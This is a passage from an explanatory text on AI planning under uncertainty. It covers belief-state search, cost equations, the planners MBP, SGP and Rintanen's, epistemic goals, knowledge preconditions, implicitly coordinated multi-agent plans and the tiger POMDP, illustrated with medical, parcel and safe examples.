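Most of the combinations contribute nothing to the plan. In Rintanen's version, two tests together identify any of the n illnesses. With five illnesses, the first round of combination produces 3,456 belief states, only one of which is useful. With eight illnesses, it produces 58,320, and the version of his planner that generates them all does not finish in a reasonable time.

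The order of combining belief states doesn't affect the result, so the planner can combine many at once and avoid producing the same ones repeatedly. It can also skip combinations that no single action could lead into. At one point in a six-block stacking problem, this reduced the number of combinations from about 2 × 10²⁵ to 10,000.

### Choosing an action, then waiting for the result

A forward planner starts from b₀ and builds an *and-or graph* of belief states. A belief state has a solution if at least one of its actions does, since the agent can choose which action to take. An action has a solution only if every belief state it may lead to has one, since the agent cannot choose the result of an observation and the plan needs a continuation for every possible result.

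From {1, 2, 3}, the doctor has five actions. The three drugs lead to belief states in which the patient may be dead, and no plan can reach the goal from there. Test 1 leads to {1} and {2, 3}, and the planner has to solve both. In {2, 3}, repeating test 1 leads back to {2, 3}.

Bertoli and colleagues' planner, MBP, avoids loops. It stops expanding a branch when it reaches a belief state that occurred earlier on the same path. It also stores the belief states for which it has found plans. If it later reaches a subset of one of these, it reuses the stored plan.

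To find the best plan as well as any plan, the planner needs costs. Let W(b) be the lowest cost at which the agent can be sure of reaching the goal from b. For any b inside G, W(b) is 0. Otherwise Bonet and Geffner define it by a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the cost of a belief state through the costs of those that may follow it:

W(b) = min over a ∈ A(b) of [ c(a) + max over o ∈ O(a, b) of W(bₐᵒ) ]

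O(a, b) is the set of observations the agent might make after doing a in b, and bₐᵒ is the part of bₐ compatible with observation o. The minimum is over actions because the agent chooses the action, and the maximum is over observations because the plan has to allow for the worst one.

Each action adds 1 to W, so W({1}), W({2}) and W({3}) are all 1, because one drug reaches the goal. The best action in {2, 3} is test 2, so W({2, 3}) = 1 + max(1, 1) = 2. For the initial belief state, test 1 gives W({1, 2, 3}) = 1 + max(1, 2) = 3, which is the worst-case length of the plan. Starting with test 2 also gives 3.

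The planner could calculate these values in order because every useful action leads to a smaller belief state. In general, actions can lead back to earlier belief states, so Bonet and Geffner instead use *real-time dynamic programming*, which improves its estimates of W through simulated runs. The estimate for each belief state starts as the heuristic h from conformant planning, the worst-case cost for an agent that sees the true state. In each belief state, the planner takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, replaces the belief state's estimate with that cost, and draws a possible observation at random. The run ends at the goal, and the next run starts with the updated estimates.

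An agent that sees the disease needs only one drug, so h is 1 for every set of untreated diseases. In the first run, either test appears to lead from {1, 2, 3} to the goal at a cost of 2. Suppose the planner picks test 1 and the result is negative. In {2, 3}, repeating test 1 appears as good as doing test 2, because the estimate for {2, 3} is still 1. If the planner repeats test 1, it raises that estimate to 2. Repeating test 1 again would then appear to cost 3, so the planner moves on to test 2. After enough runs, the estimate for {1, 2, 3} reaches 3.

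Bonet and Geffner point out that if the number of belief states is finite and the heuristic never overestimates, the runs cannot get stuck in a loop, and the resulting choices approach an optimal plan. However, the method does not guarantee an optimal plan after any particular number of runs.

### How many tests it takes

The heuristic h doesn't count the actions needed to gather information, so it works poorly for diagnosis. Bonet and Geffner propose a better heuristic for problems in which the agent has to identify the true state and its actions only gather information. If each test has at most k possible results, telling |b| states apart takes at least logₖ |b| tests in the worst case.

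A test with k results divides the states in b into at most k groups, so the largest group contains at least |b| / k states. If the true state is in the largest group after every test, at least |b| / kᵗ states remain after t tests. To guarantee that only one state remains, the agent needs |b| / kᵗ ≤ 1, so t must be at least logₖ |b|.

Telling three diseases apart using tests with two results takes at least log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 tests in the worst case, so the doctor needs at least two. Giving the drug adds a third step, so no plan has a better worst case than the three-step plan above.

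Some problems meet the bound exactly. Suppose one of nine coins is heavier than the others, and the agent has a balance with two pans. A weighing has three possible results, and log₃ 9 is 2, so the bound is two weighings. Two are enough, because the agent can weigh three coins against three others, which narrows the search to three coins, and then weigh one of these against another.

The doctor's tests are usually less efficient. If there are eight diseases and each test detects only one, a negative result rules out a single disease, so the worst case takes seven tests. The fewest yes-or-no tests that can guarantee a diagnosis is three, and each would have to halve the remaining diseases. Rintanen's benchmark uses two tests for up to eight diseases. To distinguish all eight, at least one test must have three or more possible results, since two yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most four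 diseases.

The bound applies only if the agent needs to identify the state. If drug 2 also cured disease 3, the doctor could give it after a negative result on test 1, without knowing which of the two diseases the patient had.

### Finding out as a goal

An *epistemic goal* is a goal about what the agent knows, such as the vacuum robot's task of finding out whether a square was dirty. If the doctor only has to find out whether the patient has disease 1, the belief states {1} and {2, 3} both satisfy the goal, and test 1 is a complete plan. If the doctor has to find out which disease the patient has, test 2 may also be needed, but no drug is.

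Such a goal doesn't require the patient to survive. The doctor could also find out whether the patient had disease 1 by giving drug 1 and waiting to see whether the patient lived. That takes one step, the same as the test, so a planner that counts only steps would rank the two equally. The modeller has to add the requirement that the patient stays alive.

Knowledge also determines where a plan may branch. While planning, the doctor cannot predict the result of test 1, but he can predict that he will know it after the test, which is enough to let the plan branch on it. The planner that Petrick and Bacchus describe in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing* keeps a list of facts whose truth value the agent will learn in this way, and allows a plan to branch on them.

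Petrick and Bacchus store formulas about the agent's knowledge instead of listing the possible states. This saves a great deal of work on some problems, but the formulas cannot represent every belief state. They can express that the patient has exactly one of two diseases, but not that the patient has at least one and perhaps both. A belief state represents the second case with three states.

An agent may also need to know something throughout a plan, not just at its end. *A Framework for Planning with Extended Goals under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes goals that combine conditions on knowledge with conditions on time, and uses a monitor to check what the agent knows as the plan runs. Such a goal could require that the doctor always know whether the patient is stable.

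### Planners on the medical problem

*Planning for Contingencies*, which describes an earlier planner named Cassandra, says that such a planner must be able to, among other things, plan for all possible outcomes and schedule sensing actions. Weld and colleagues claimed that SGP was relatively fast and avoided some forms of incompleteness in Cassandra, which may miss a plan that exists.

Bonet and Geffner compared their planner with SGP on medical problems with two to five diseases. They ran the version of their method that minimises average cost, treating all possibilities as equally likely. The times are in seconds.

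| Diseases | SGP | Bonet and Geffner | Average cost of their plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 3.000 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 1.173 | 4.333 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 1.315 | 5.000 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.759 | 4.600 |

Their version is a different problem from the one solved earlier. The patient may also be healthy, and the average cost with three diseases is well above the earlier plan's 2.67 steps. Their table lists 20 states for five diseases, fewer than the 36 for four. The 20 may be a misprint, since Rintanen lists 48 and his counts for two, three and four diseases match theirs.

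Bonet and Geffner conclude that their planner scales more smoothly and solves the larger problems faster. The first claim fits the figures, since from four diseases to five SGP's time grew elevenfold and theirs grew by about a third. Only the last row supports the second claim. Their times also exclude translating and compiling each problem, which they say takes about two seconds, longer than any total in their column. With those two seconds included, SGP would be faster in all four rows.

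*Planning in Nondeterministic Domains under Partial Observability via Symbolic Model Checking* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2001) presented the first of several published versions of MBP. This version searched depth-first, following one path as far as it went before trying another. Bertoli and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in a technical report the same year. The search sometimes produced extremely deep plans, and after a bad early choice it had to explore a whole hopeless region before it could go back. The new version kept the entire and-or graph in memory, so it could switch to a more promising path at any time.

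Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues gave the fullest account in *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (2006). MBP searches the and-or graph forwards and represents each set of states by a binary decision diagram, a compact encoding of a logical formula. They proved that the algorithm always terminates, returns only correct plans, and finds a strong plan whenever one exists. They also compared several ways of choosing which belief state to expand next. The strategy that consistently worked best combined an estimate of the distance to the goal with a preference for reducing the agent's uncertainty. On a wide selection of problems, MBP was often orders of magnitude faster than other state-of-the-art planners.

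Those results come from MBP's developers, but Rintanen had already tested an earlier version of MBP against his own planner and Bonet and Geffner's. These are his times for the medical problem, in seconds, with a limit of 1,200. He ran two versions of his planner, one that generates every combination and one that starts with the largest belief states.

| Illnesses | Bonet and Geffner | MBP | Rintanen, all combinations | Rintanen, largest first |
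|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.51 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 0.03 | 36.46 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 0.08 | over 1,200 | 4.19 |
| 6 | 3.44 | 0.05 | over 1,200 | 328.38 |
| 8 | 20.41 | 0.09 | over 1,200 | over 1,200 |

MBP did far better on this problem, but not on every problem. On a fully observable problem of stacking five blocks, it ran out of time, while the better version of Rintanen's planner took about six seconds. Extra observation variables slowed MBP down even when they were redundant. With three blocks, observing which block was on which was enough to identify the state, and MBP took 0.13 seconds. When it could also observe which blocks were clear and which were on the table, it took 31 seconds.

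Rintanen had expected backward search to do better whenever an agent could reach the goal from a large belief state, but he concluded that his results did not confirm this.

### Cured, and known to be cured

Every plan so far ends within a bounded number of steps. Now suppose that a dose of the right drug may fail, and that extra doses do no harm to a patient who has already recovered. Any number of doses may fail, but the next may still work, so the plan needs a loop in which the doctor gives a dose, checks the patient, and repeats if the patient is still ill. W is infinite for this problem because in the worst case every dose fails. Rintanen's planner and the 2001 versions of MBP do not produce plans with loops.

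A *strong cyclic plan* may repeat actions, but only while the goal can still be reached. Bertoli, Cimatti and Pistore (2006), in *Towards Strong Cyclic Planning under Partial Observability*, found that even defining such a plan was difficult when the agent cannot see the whole state. An agent with full observability sees that it has reached the goal and leaves the loop, but one with partial observability may reach the goal without noticing.

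This can also happen in plans without loops, as it did to the sensorless robot that started at its goal. That robot stopped when its plan ended, but a loop has no fixed end, so the agent has to use what it observes to decide when to stop.

If the doctor can check for a cure after each dose, the belief state goes from {ill, cured} to either {ill} or {cured}, and the treatment ends as soon as it has worked. If the laboratory takes a day to report, the patient may have been well for a day before the doctor knows. If the doctor cannot check, the belief state after every dose is {ill, cured}, so although the patient will almost certainly recover, the doctor will never know that it has happened.

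Bertoli and colleagues therefore define several degrees of solution, which they regard as equally interesting, according to how much delay each allows between reaching the goal and detecting it. Which one the doctor needs depends on what another dose would do. If it is harmless, a day's delay only wastes some medicine, but if it would kill a patient who has already recovered, the doctor must have the test result before giving it.

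## A parcel in one of two post offices: when an action is applicable

The rule for applicable actions never excluded anything in the medical problem, because a doctor can give any drug to any patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* has an example in which the rule excludes the most important action. A father has ordered a birthday present for his daughter, and the parcel is waiting at the post office. He has to have it home and wrapped before the next day. If there is only one post office, the plan is to go there, pick up the parcel, go home and wrap it.

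Now suppose there are two post offices and the father doesn't know which one has the parcel. His initial belief state contains two states, one for each office. He can go to office 1 in both. Picking up the parcel there has three preconditions: he is at office 1, the parcel is at office 1, and he does not already have it. The second holds in only one of the two states, so the standard rule excludes the action. It excludes picking up the parcel at office 2 for the same reason. The father therefore has no plan under this rule, even though there is a four-step plan for each place the parcel might be.

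### Why one possible state is enough to exclude an action

Without the rule, the planner could accept a plan that works only if the parcel is at the right office, though the rule can look too cautious because nothing stops the father from walking up to the counter and asking. To progress the belief state, the planner works out where the action leads from each possible state, and the model defines no next state for picking up a parcel that is somewhere else. If the planner left out the state in which the parcel is at the other office, the new belief state would contain only the state in which the father has the parcel. The planner would then count going to office 1 as a plan that always works, and it would count going to office 2 as one for the same reason.

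The rule also follows from how an agent chooses its actions. To pick up the parcel at office 1 only when it is there, the father would have to act differently in the two states, but he has no information to tell them apart. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* calls the general principle *knowledge of preconditions*: if a condition is necessary for performing an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary.

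To see why the principle holds, suppose an agent performs action a in state s without knowing that the necessary condition is true. Then, as far as it knows, it could instead be in a state t where the condition is false. It has the same information in both states, so it would also perform a in t, which is impossible if the condition is necessary. The argument assumes that the agent's choice depends only on its information. An agent that tossed a coin might happen to act only when the condition was true, but it could not rely on this when planning.

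So the father needs to find out where the parcel is. If he can phone office 1 before he leaves, the call splits his belief state in two, and picking up the parcel becomes applicable once he reaches the right office. This conditional plan takes five actions wherever the parcel is: the call, the trip, the pickup, the trip home and the wrapping.

When there are many actions, preconditions also greatly reduce the number that the planner has to consider. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* points out that a modeller could instead leave them out and let the agent execute any action at any time, as models with probabilities usually do.

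### Trying to pick up the parcel

The father could also go to office 1 and try to pick up the parcel. To model this, *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* replaces "pick up" with an action that has two *events*, each with its own precondition and effect. If the father and the parcel are both at the office, he gets the parcel. If he is at the office and the parcel is not, nothing changes. At office 1, one of these events can happen in every state he considers possible, so the attempt is applicable. At home, neither event can happen, so the attempt is not applicable.

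With attempts, the father can reach his goal by a fixed sequence of six actions.

| Action | Where the parcel may be afterwards | Size of the belief state |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | office 1 or office 2 | 2 |
| Go to office 1 | office 1 or office 2 | 2 |
| Try to pick up the parcel | in his hands or at office 2 | 2 |
| Go to office 2 | in his hands or at office 2 | 2 |
| Try to pick up the parcel | in his hands | 1 |
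| Go home | in his hands | 1 |
| Wrap the parcel | in his hands, wrapped | 1 |

If he already has the parcel when he reaches office 2, the second attempt does nothing. The plan would work even if he never noticed whether he had the parcel, like the plan of the agent that dunks every package in the toilet. If he does notice, he can go home after a successful first attempt, which shortens the plan to four actions. If the two offices are equally likely, he needs five actions on average, the same as with the phone call, but six in the worst case. This worst-case gap grows with the number of offices. With ten offices and no calls, he may need 22 actions. If he can phone them one at a time, he needs at most 13, nine calls and four other actions, since nine negative answers leave only the tenth office.

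The table has two entries of size 2 that mean different things. When the father arrives at office 1, he doesn't know where the parcel is. After his attempt he will know, because he will either be holding the parcel or not. The belief state after the attempt contains two states only because he is planning at home and can't predict which one he will be in. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* calls the first kind *run-time uncertainty* and the second *plan-time uncertainty*. A single set of states cannot represent this difference, so one remedy is to use a set of belief states. The planner would then store one belief state containing two states for the arrival at office 1, and two belief states containing one state each for after the attempt.

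If the attempt fails, the father learns directly that he hasn't got the parcel, and he works out that it must be at office 2. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, calls this kind of action a test, meaning an action whose observable result depends on a condition that can't be observed. Moore's example is litmus paper. Someone who dips the paper into a solution and sees it turn red can conclude that the solution is acidic, but only if he knows that the paper has just been in the solution and how its colour depends on acidity. Someone who later finds the red paper on a table learns only that it is red. Similarly, a stranger who saw the father leave office 1 empty-handed would learn nothing about office 2.

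Moore's exact account of what an agent learns from such an action amounts to progressing the belief state and then intersecting the result with an observation class. Because the account covers every state that remains possible, it also determines what the agent does not learn.

Suppose the parcel is at office 2, and the father tries at office 1 and then goes home. The state is the same as before he left, but he knows more. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* uses this case to argue against models that fix which states an agent can tell apart. The argument works against a model in which this division alone determines what the agent knows, but not against Rintanen's observation classes when the agent also keeps a belief state. If "the father has the parcel" is an observation variable, the failed attempt removes the state with the parcel at office 1 from his belief state, and the trip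 home does not add it back. The classes would need to depend on the action if nothing observable in the resulting state showed the outcome of the attempt, for example if the clerk only shook his head.

### The same actions in states that look alike

Game theorists avoid the question by restricting the model. In a game with imperfect information, such as a card game with hidden hands, a player's *information set* contains the positions that the player cannot tell apart on their turn. By definition, the same moves are available in every position in an information set.

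The father's original problem breaks this condition because he can't tell the two states at office 1 apart, but "pick up" is possible in only one of them. To turn the problem into a game, a modeller would have to change it. The modeller could remove the action from both states, replace it in both with an attempt to pick up the parcel, or let the father see whether the parcel is there, which would put the two states in separate information sets. After any of these changes, an action that is executable in one state of an information set is executable in all of them, so checking one state is enough.

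An information set reflects everything the player has learned, including what he remembers, whereas an observation class depends only on what the agent sees now. Suppose someone at office 1 has told the father by phone that the parcel is there. When he arrives, the office looks the same as it would if the parcel were elsewhere. If all states that look the same had to have the same applicable actions, he could not pick up the parcel even though he knew it was there. With information sets he can, because the call has already put the two states in different sets.

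If the available actions could differ between states that a player cannot otherwise tell apart, the player could work out the hidden state from the list of actions. Suppose a program simulates the father's errand and shows him a menu of available actions. If "pick up" appears at office 1 only when the parcel is there, he learns where the parcel is without trying to pick it up. If the menu at home also listed "have a courier fetch the parcel from office 1" only when this was possible, he would know before he left the house.

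The robot without sensors shows how much such a list can reveal. In the three-by-three room, it had no applicable move if moves towards a wall were not executable. But suppose its control program lists the moves that are executable at its true position. In the north-west corner the list is East and South, in the middle of the north side it is West, East and South, and so on. All nine lists are different, so the robot would know its exact position before it moved.

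For planning, a visible list of applicable actions is therefore an observation. If the list is L, the agent should keep only the states s in its belief state for which A(s) = L. A program that shows no list but rejects an impossible action with an error message reveals the same information one action at a time. If the agent can carry on after the error, its actions are in effect attempts.

| Treatment | What the father can do at office 1 | How he can find out where the parcel is |
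|---|---|---|
| The precondition must hold in every possible state | pick up the parcel only if he already knows it is there | by a separate action, such as a phone call |
| An attempt replaces the action | try, whatever he knows | from the success or failure of the attempt |
| States he cannot tell apart offer the same actions | whatever the modeller has allowed in both states | from a call or an attempt, but not from the list of actions |

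The standard rule is the easiest to apply because it works with any model and doesn't change the actions. But it forbids attempts that would do no harm if they failed. Allowing attempts gives the agent more freedom, but the modeller has to know what happens when they fail.

### Actions that cannot succeed and actions that do harm

The parcel attempt has no effect when it fails, and neither does the sensorless robot's move when it walks into a wall. These are assumptions about the world and may be wrong. Suppose that when someone asks for a parcel at the wrong office, the clerk marks it as unclaimed and the other office sends it back. The father can still ask at either office, so the attempt is applicable. The planner has to reject it, though, because in one of the father's two possible states it leads to a state from which no plan reaches the goal.

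A wrong drug is also an action of this kind, since the doctor can give it but the patient dies. A modeller might write "the patient has disease 2" as a precondition of drug 2. This makes no difference to a planner that accepts only strong plans, because a strong plan cannot include a drug that may kill the patient. But it matters if the modeller replaces the three drugs with attempts that have no effect when the precondition is false. The planner would then find a plan that gives all three drugs in turn without any tests, which a real doctor could not safely follow.

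The precondition also rules out a choice the doctor may want to make. Suppose the patient has disease 2 or 3, no test can distinguish them, and both are fatal without treatment. If each drug requires the matching disease, neither is applicable and the doctor can only watch. If the model instead includes the patient's death as a possible effect, a planner that allows risks can compare giving drug 2 with doing nothing. A precondition should therefore describe what makes an action possible, and the model should treat harm as an effect or a cost.

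### Knowing that a combination exists

Some plans fail even though every action in them is possible and harmless. In Moore's example of a locked safe, anyone of normal abilities can physically dial the combination, and doing so would open the safe. But it would be misleading to say that someone who doesn't know the combination could open the safe this way. Moore distinguishes the physical requirements of a plan from the information the agent needs to carry it out, which later writers call *knowledge preconditions*.

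Suppose the combination has three digits. The owner's belief state then contains 1,000 states, one for each combination. He can dial 417 in every state, but doing so opens the safe in only one. "Dial the combination" opens the safe in every state, but it stands for a different movement of the dial in each.

The standard rule has a gap. If a modeller lists "dial the combination" as an action whose effect is always an open safe, the action is executable in all 1,000 states, and the planner will find a one-step plan even though the owner doesn't know what to dial. The same thing happens in the father's problem, since "go to the office that has the parcel" is executable in both of his possible states. The rule works only if each action in the model stands for the same behaviour in every state that the agent considers possible.

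Moore's analysis makes this requirement explicit. An agent can achieve P by a simple action if it knows what action to take and knows that P would result:

∃x Know(agent, x = act, and P would be true after the agent does act)

Here "act" is a description such as "dial the combination", and x is the particular action it describes. The owner knows that some action fits the description, which is written with ∃x inside "Know". For him to open the safe, there must be a particular action that he knows fits the description, which is written with ∃x outside. Moore illustrates the difference with "Ralph knows that someone is a spy", which can mean either that Ralph knows there are spies, as most people do, or that there is a particular person whom Ralph knows to be a spy.

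In terms of belief states, the agent knows which action a description refers to if the description refers to the same action in every possible state. Moore borrows the term *rigid designators* from philosophy for expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible world, such as a telephone number written out in digits. "Mary's telephone number" can refer to different numbers in different states, so John may know that Mary and Bill share a number and still not know what to dial.

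The owner may have the combination written on a piece of paper. He doesn't yet know which numbers he will dial, but he knows he can find out by reading the paper. Moore's definition therefore has a second part, for actions with several steps. The agent must know what to do first, and know that after this step it will be able to achieve the goal by doing the rest. The father's phone call fits this definition, and so does the doctor's first test. The owner could also dial all 1,000 combinations in order. He knows exactly what to dial and that it will work, provided that wrong combinations do no harm. If the safe locked permanently after three mistakes, he could no longer be sure that this plan would work.

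In Moore's view, a description of an action seldom needs to include its knowledge preconditions. These follow from the general requirement that the agent know which action it is, together with a definition of the action in simpler steps. To put one block on another, for example, a robot has to move its hand to the first block, grasp it, move its hand to the top of the second and let go. The definition includes the locations of both blocks, so the robot needs to know them.

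Morgenstern (1987), in *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans*, also examined what an agent must know before it can act. Lochbaum, in *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing*, restates five of her observations. An agent needs a recipe for any act that is not basic, where a basic act is one it can perform at will. Every agent has some basic acts. An agent must also be able to identify the objects involved in an act. It may know an act under some descriptions and not others. The knowledge it needs for a complex act comes from the knowledge it needs for the parts. The father knows how to collect a parcel, and he can walk and talk without a recipe. But he cannot identify the office, which he knows only as "the one that has the parcel".

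Whether a description is good enough depends on the purpose. To send John a letter, one needs the postal address of his house, but to visit him it may be enough to know that it is the only yellow house on Cherry Street. Lochbaum uses these requirements to explain why people ask questions while they work together. In one recorded conversation, an expert tells an apprentice to remove the flywheel from an air compressor. The apprentice first asks how to do it, because he lacks a recipe. Later he can find only one of the two screws and asks where the other is, because he cannot identify an object in the recipe.

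A belief state can represent the missing screw by including one state for each place the screw might be. It is less suited to the missing recipe, because the planning model assumes that the agent knows its actions and their effects.

### One plan for all states, or a plan for each

The owner of the safe can make two claims that sound alike. In each possible state, there is a number that opens the safe. There is also, he might claim, a number that opens the safe in every possible state. The first is true and the second is false. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, bases a definition of knowing how on the corresponding difference between plans. Let σ be a plan and s a possible state:

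∃σ ∀s: one plan works in all possible states

∀s ∃σ: in each possible state, some plan works

Only the first counts as knowing how. If "pick up" is the only way to collect the parcel and the father can't phone, only the second is true. If attempts are allowed, the first is also true, because the six-action plan works in both states.

Wang takes the idea from conformant planning. In one example, a person on a floor plan knows that she is at one of several marked places, but not which. Moving right and then up brings her to safety from any of them, so she knows how to reach safety. Moving only up, or right twice, works from some places but not from others. Wang also considers a patient whose symptom may have either of two causes. The treatments for the two causes use the same two steps in opposite orders. The doctor can cure the patient if he learns the cause, but he does not know how to if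 he knows only the symptom.

Wang's definition requires a plan to be *strongly executable* and to always end at the goal. A plan is strongly executable if, after each action, the next one is possible in every state the agent may have reached. This applies the standard applicability rule at every step. A plan can therefore fail by getting stuck or by ending in the wrong place, like the two failures above, in which an action is impossible or does harm.

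The agent also has to be able to guarantee the result, so someone who wins a lottery did not know how to win it. But a chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake. Wang allows for this by making know-how conditional. The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that a single plan leads to φ from every state in which ψ is true. For the chef, ψ includes having the ingredients.

If an agent knows how to get from p to r and from r to q, it knows how to get from p to q, because it can carry out the first plan and then the second. But an agent that knows how to reach q from p₁ and from p₂ may not know how to reach it when it knows only that "p₁ or p₂" holds. The doctor without test 2, for example, had a cure for each of diseases 2 and 3 but no plan for {2, 3}.

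The definition is too strict in one respect. Wang's plans are fixed sequences, so under the definition a doctor with accurate tests does not know how to cure a patient who has one of three diseases, because the right drug depends on the test results. A natural correction is to let σ be a conditional plan. The order of the quantifiers stays the same, because the doctor still has one plan for all three diseases, which specifies what to do after each result.

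### A key under the mat

A planner may also have to judge whether an action is applicable for someone else. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) describes two friends, Anne and Bob. Bob wants to borrow Anne's flat while she is on holiday, and Anne is happy to lend it. She could put the key under the doormat, and Bob could take it when he arrives and open the door. Each action in this plan would succeed, but when Bob arrives he won't know that the key is there.

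Engesser and colleagues represent what each agent knows using *dynamic epistemic logic*, a logic of how actions change knowledge. Their term for a state is a *world*. An *epistemic state* (M, W_d) consists of a model M and a set W_d of *designated worlds*. The model contains the worlds and records which ones each agent cannot tell apart. From an agent's own perspective, the designated worlds are those the agent considers possible, so they serve as the belief state.

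An *epistemic action* (E, E_d) has the same structure, with events in place of worlds. E contains the events, their preconditions and effects, and a record of which events each agent cannot tell apart. The designated events E_d are the ones that may happen. The action is applicable in the epistemic state if

for every w ∈ W_d there is an e ∈ E_d such that (M, w) ⊨ pre(e)

The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", and pre(e) is the precondition of event e. The condition therefore requires that at least one of the action's events can happen in every world the agent considers possible. For an action with only one event, this is the standard rule. The father's "pick up" is not applicable because its only event is impossible in one of his worlds. His attempt is applicable because it has two events, and one of them can happen in each of his worlds.

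After Anne puts the key under the mat, she considers one world possible, while Bob considers two, one with the key under the mat and one without. Bob's action is to try to take the key, which succeeds if the key is there and does nothing if it isn't. The action is applicable for Bob as well as for Anne, because it has a defined outcome in both of the worlds he considers possible. Anne knows that Bob will get the key, but Bob knows only that he will either get it or find out that it isn't there.

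Engesser and colleagues assume that agents act only on plans they know will succeed. Anne knows that Bob's attempt would work, but she has to look at it from his perspective to see that he doesn't know this. She therefore cannot count on him to try. She can solve this by phoning him first, which removes the world without the key from his belief state. He then knows that his attempt will succeed.

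They call such a plan *implicitly coordinated*. Whoever performs an action in it must know, when the time comes, that the action is applicable and that the rest of the plan will work. Let ((a))φ mean that action a is applicable and that φ is true afterwards, let K_Anne and K_Bob mean "Anne knows that" and "Bob knows that", and let h mean that Bob has the key. The plan with the phone call satisfies

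K_Anne ((announce)) K_Bob ((try to take the key)) h

Anne doesn't have to tell Bob to take the key. Once he knows where it is, he can work out the rest for himself.

A real Bob would probably lift the mat without a phone call, since looking takes little effort. The strict requirement fits cases in which a failed attempt would have serious consequences or Anne can't risk a guess. Whether she needs to call also depends on what else Bob can do. If he knew that the key was either under the mat or in a flowerpot, he could try both, as the father tries both offices. He would know that this plan would succeed, so Anne would not need to call.

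Engesser and colleagues require that a branching plan assign an action to an agent only if the action is applicable from that agent's perspective, and that it assign the agent the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. Game theorists apply a similar condition to the moves available to a player, but here it applies to the moves the plan selects.

The second example shows how the knowledge an agent can rely on changes during a plan. Agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can pass it only to agent 2, who can pass it on. At first, agents 2 and 3 know that the letter is for one of them but not which one. Agent 1 can plan both steps, because the name is on the envelope and agent 2 will read it on receiving the letter. Agent 2 doesn't yet know whether passing the letter on will be right, but can already make a conditional plan to keep the letter if it is addressed to agent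 2 and otherwise give it to agent 3.

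## Two doors and a tiger: beliefs with probabilities

When the father fails to get his parcel at office 1, he knows for certain that it is at office 2. An unreliable sensor never gives such certainty. The usual example is the *tiger problem*, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, adapted from an older puzzle. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open either door or listen first. If the tiger is on the left, the agent hears it on the left with probability 0.85 and on the right with probability 0.15. If the tiger is on the right, these probabilities are swapped.

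The original version gave no figures for the rewards. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set them at 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

### Sounds that rule nothing out

The set model has two states, "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right", and the initial belief state contains both. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so progression leaves the belief state unchanged. Either sound can occur in either state, so hearing one doesn't rule out either state. Even after a hundred sounds from the left, the belief state still contains both.

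The agent can open either door in both states, but each door has the tiger behind it in one of them, so no strong plan opens a door. An agent that judges plans by their worst case would listen forever, losing 1 unit of reward each time.

A *probabilistic belief state*, or belief for short, gives each state a probability. With two states, one number is enough: let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the sound in that state, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. After a sound from the left, the new value is

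p′ = 0.85p / (0.85p + 0.15(1 − p))

When p starts at 0.5, one such sound raises it to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, p returns to 0.5. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

| Sounds from the left minus sounds from the right | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
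|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

At the start, listening gives a reward of −1 and opening a door gives −45 on average, so the agent listens. After one sound, it should listen again. An agent that acted only on the most probable state would instead open the right-hand door, which would avoid the tiger 85% of the time but give an average reward of −6.5.

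If the agent has only one action left, it should open the right-hand door when 110p − 100 is more than −1, that is, when p is above 0.9. With two actions left, Kaelbling and colleagues found that it should always listen first, however sure it is. Opening a door would reset p to 0.5, so the agent's best last action would be to listen. It would open at most one door either way, so it may as well listen before choosing.

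When the problem repeats indefinitely, the agent's best policy is to listen until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. This takes about 2.7 sounds per door and gives an average reward of about 1.08 per action, counting opening the door as an action. Waiting for a lead of three increases the reward per door but takes about 4.2 sounds, so the average reward per action falls to 0.98. An agent that faced the doors only once, with no reason to hurry, would do better to wait for a lead of three.

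The best policy also depends on the sensor's accuracy and the penalty for meeting the tiger. If the sounds are right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait until it has heard five more sounds from behind one door than the other. As that penalty falls, the best policy becomes to listen only once, and eventually not at all.

### The general model

The tiger problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by finite sets S of states, A of actions, and Ω of observations, together with three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for doing a in s. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when a has led to s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

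Let b(s) be the probability of s in the belief b. After doing a and observing o, the agent's new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is progression, with probabilities in place of a list of possible states. The factor O(s′, a, o) replaces the intersection with an observation class and reduces the weight of states in which the observation is unlikely. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation. If we track only which probabilities are zero, the formula becomes the update for sets.

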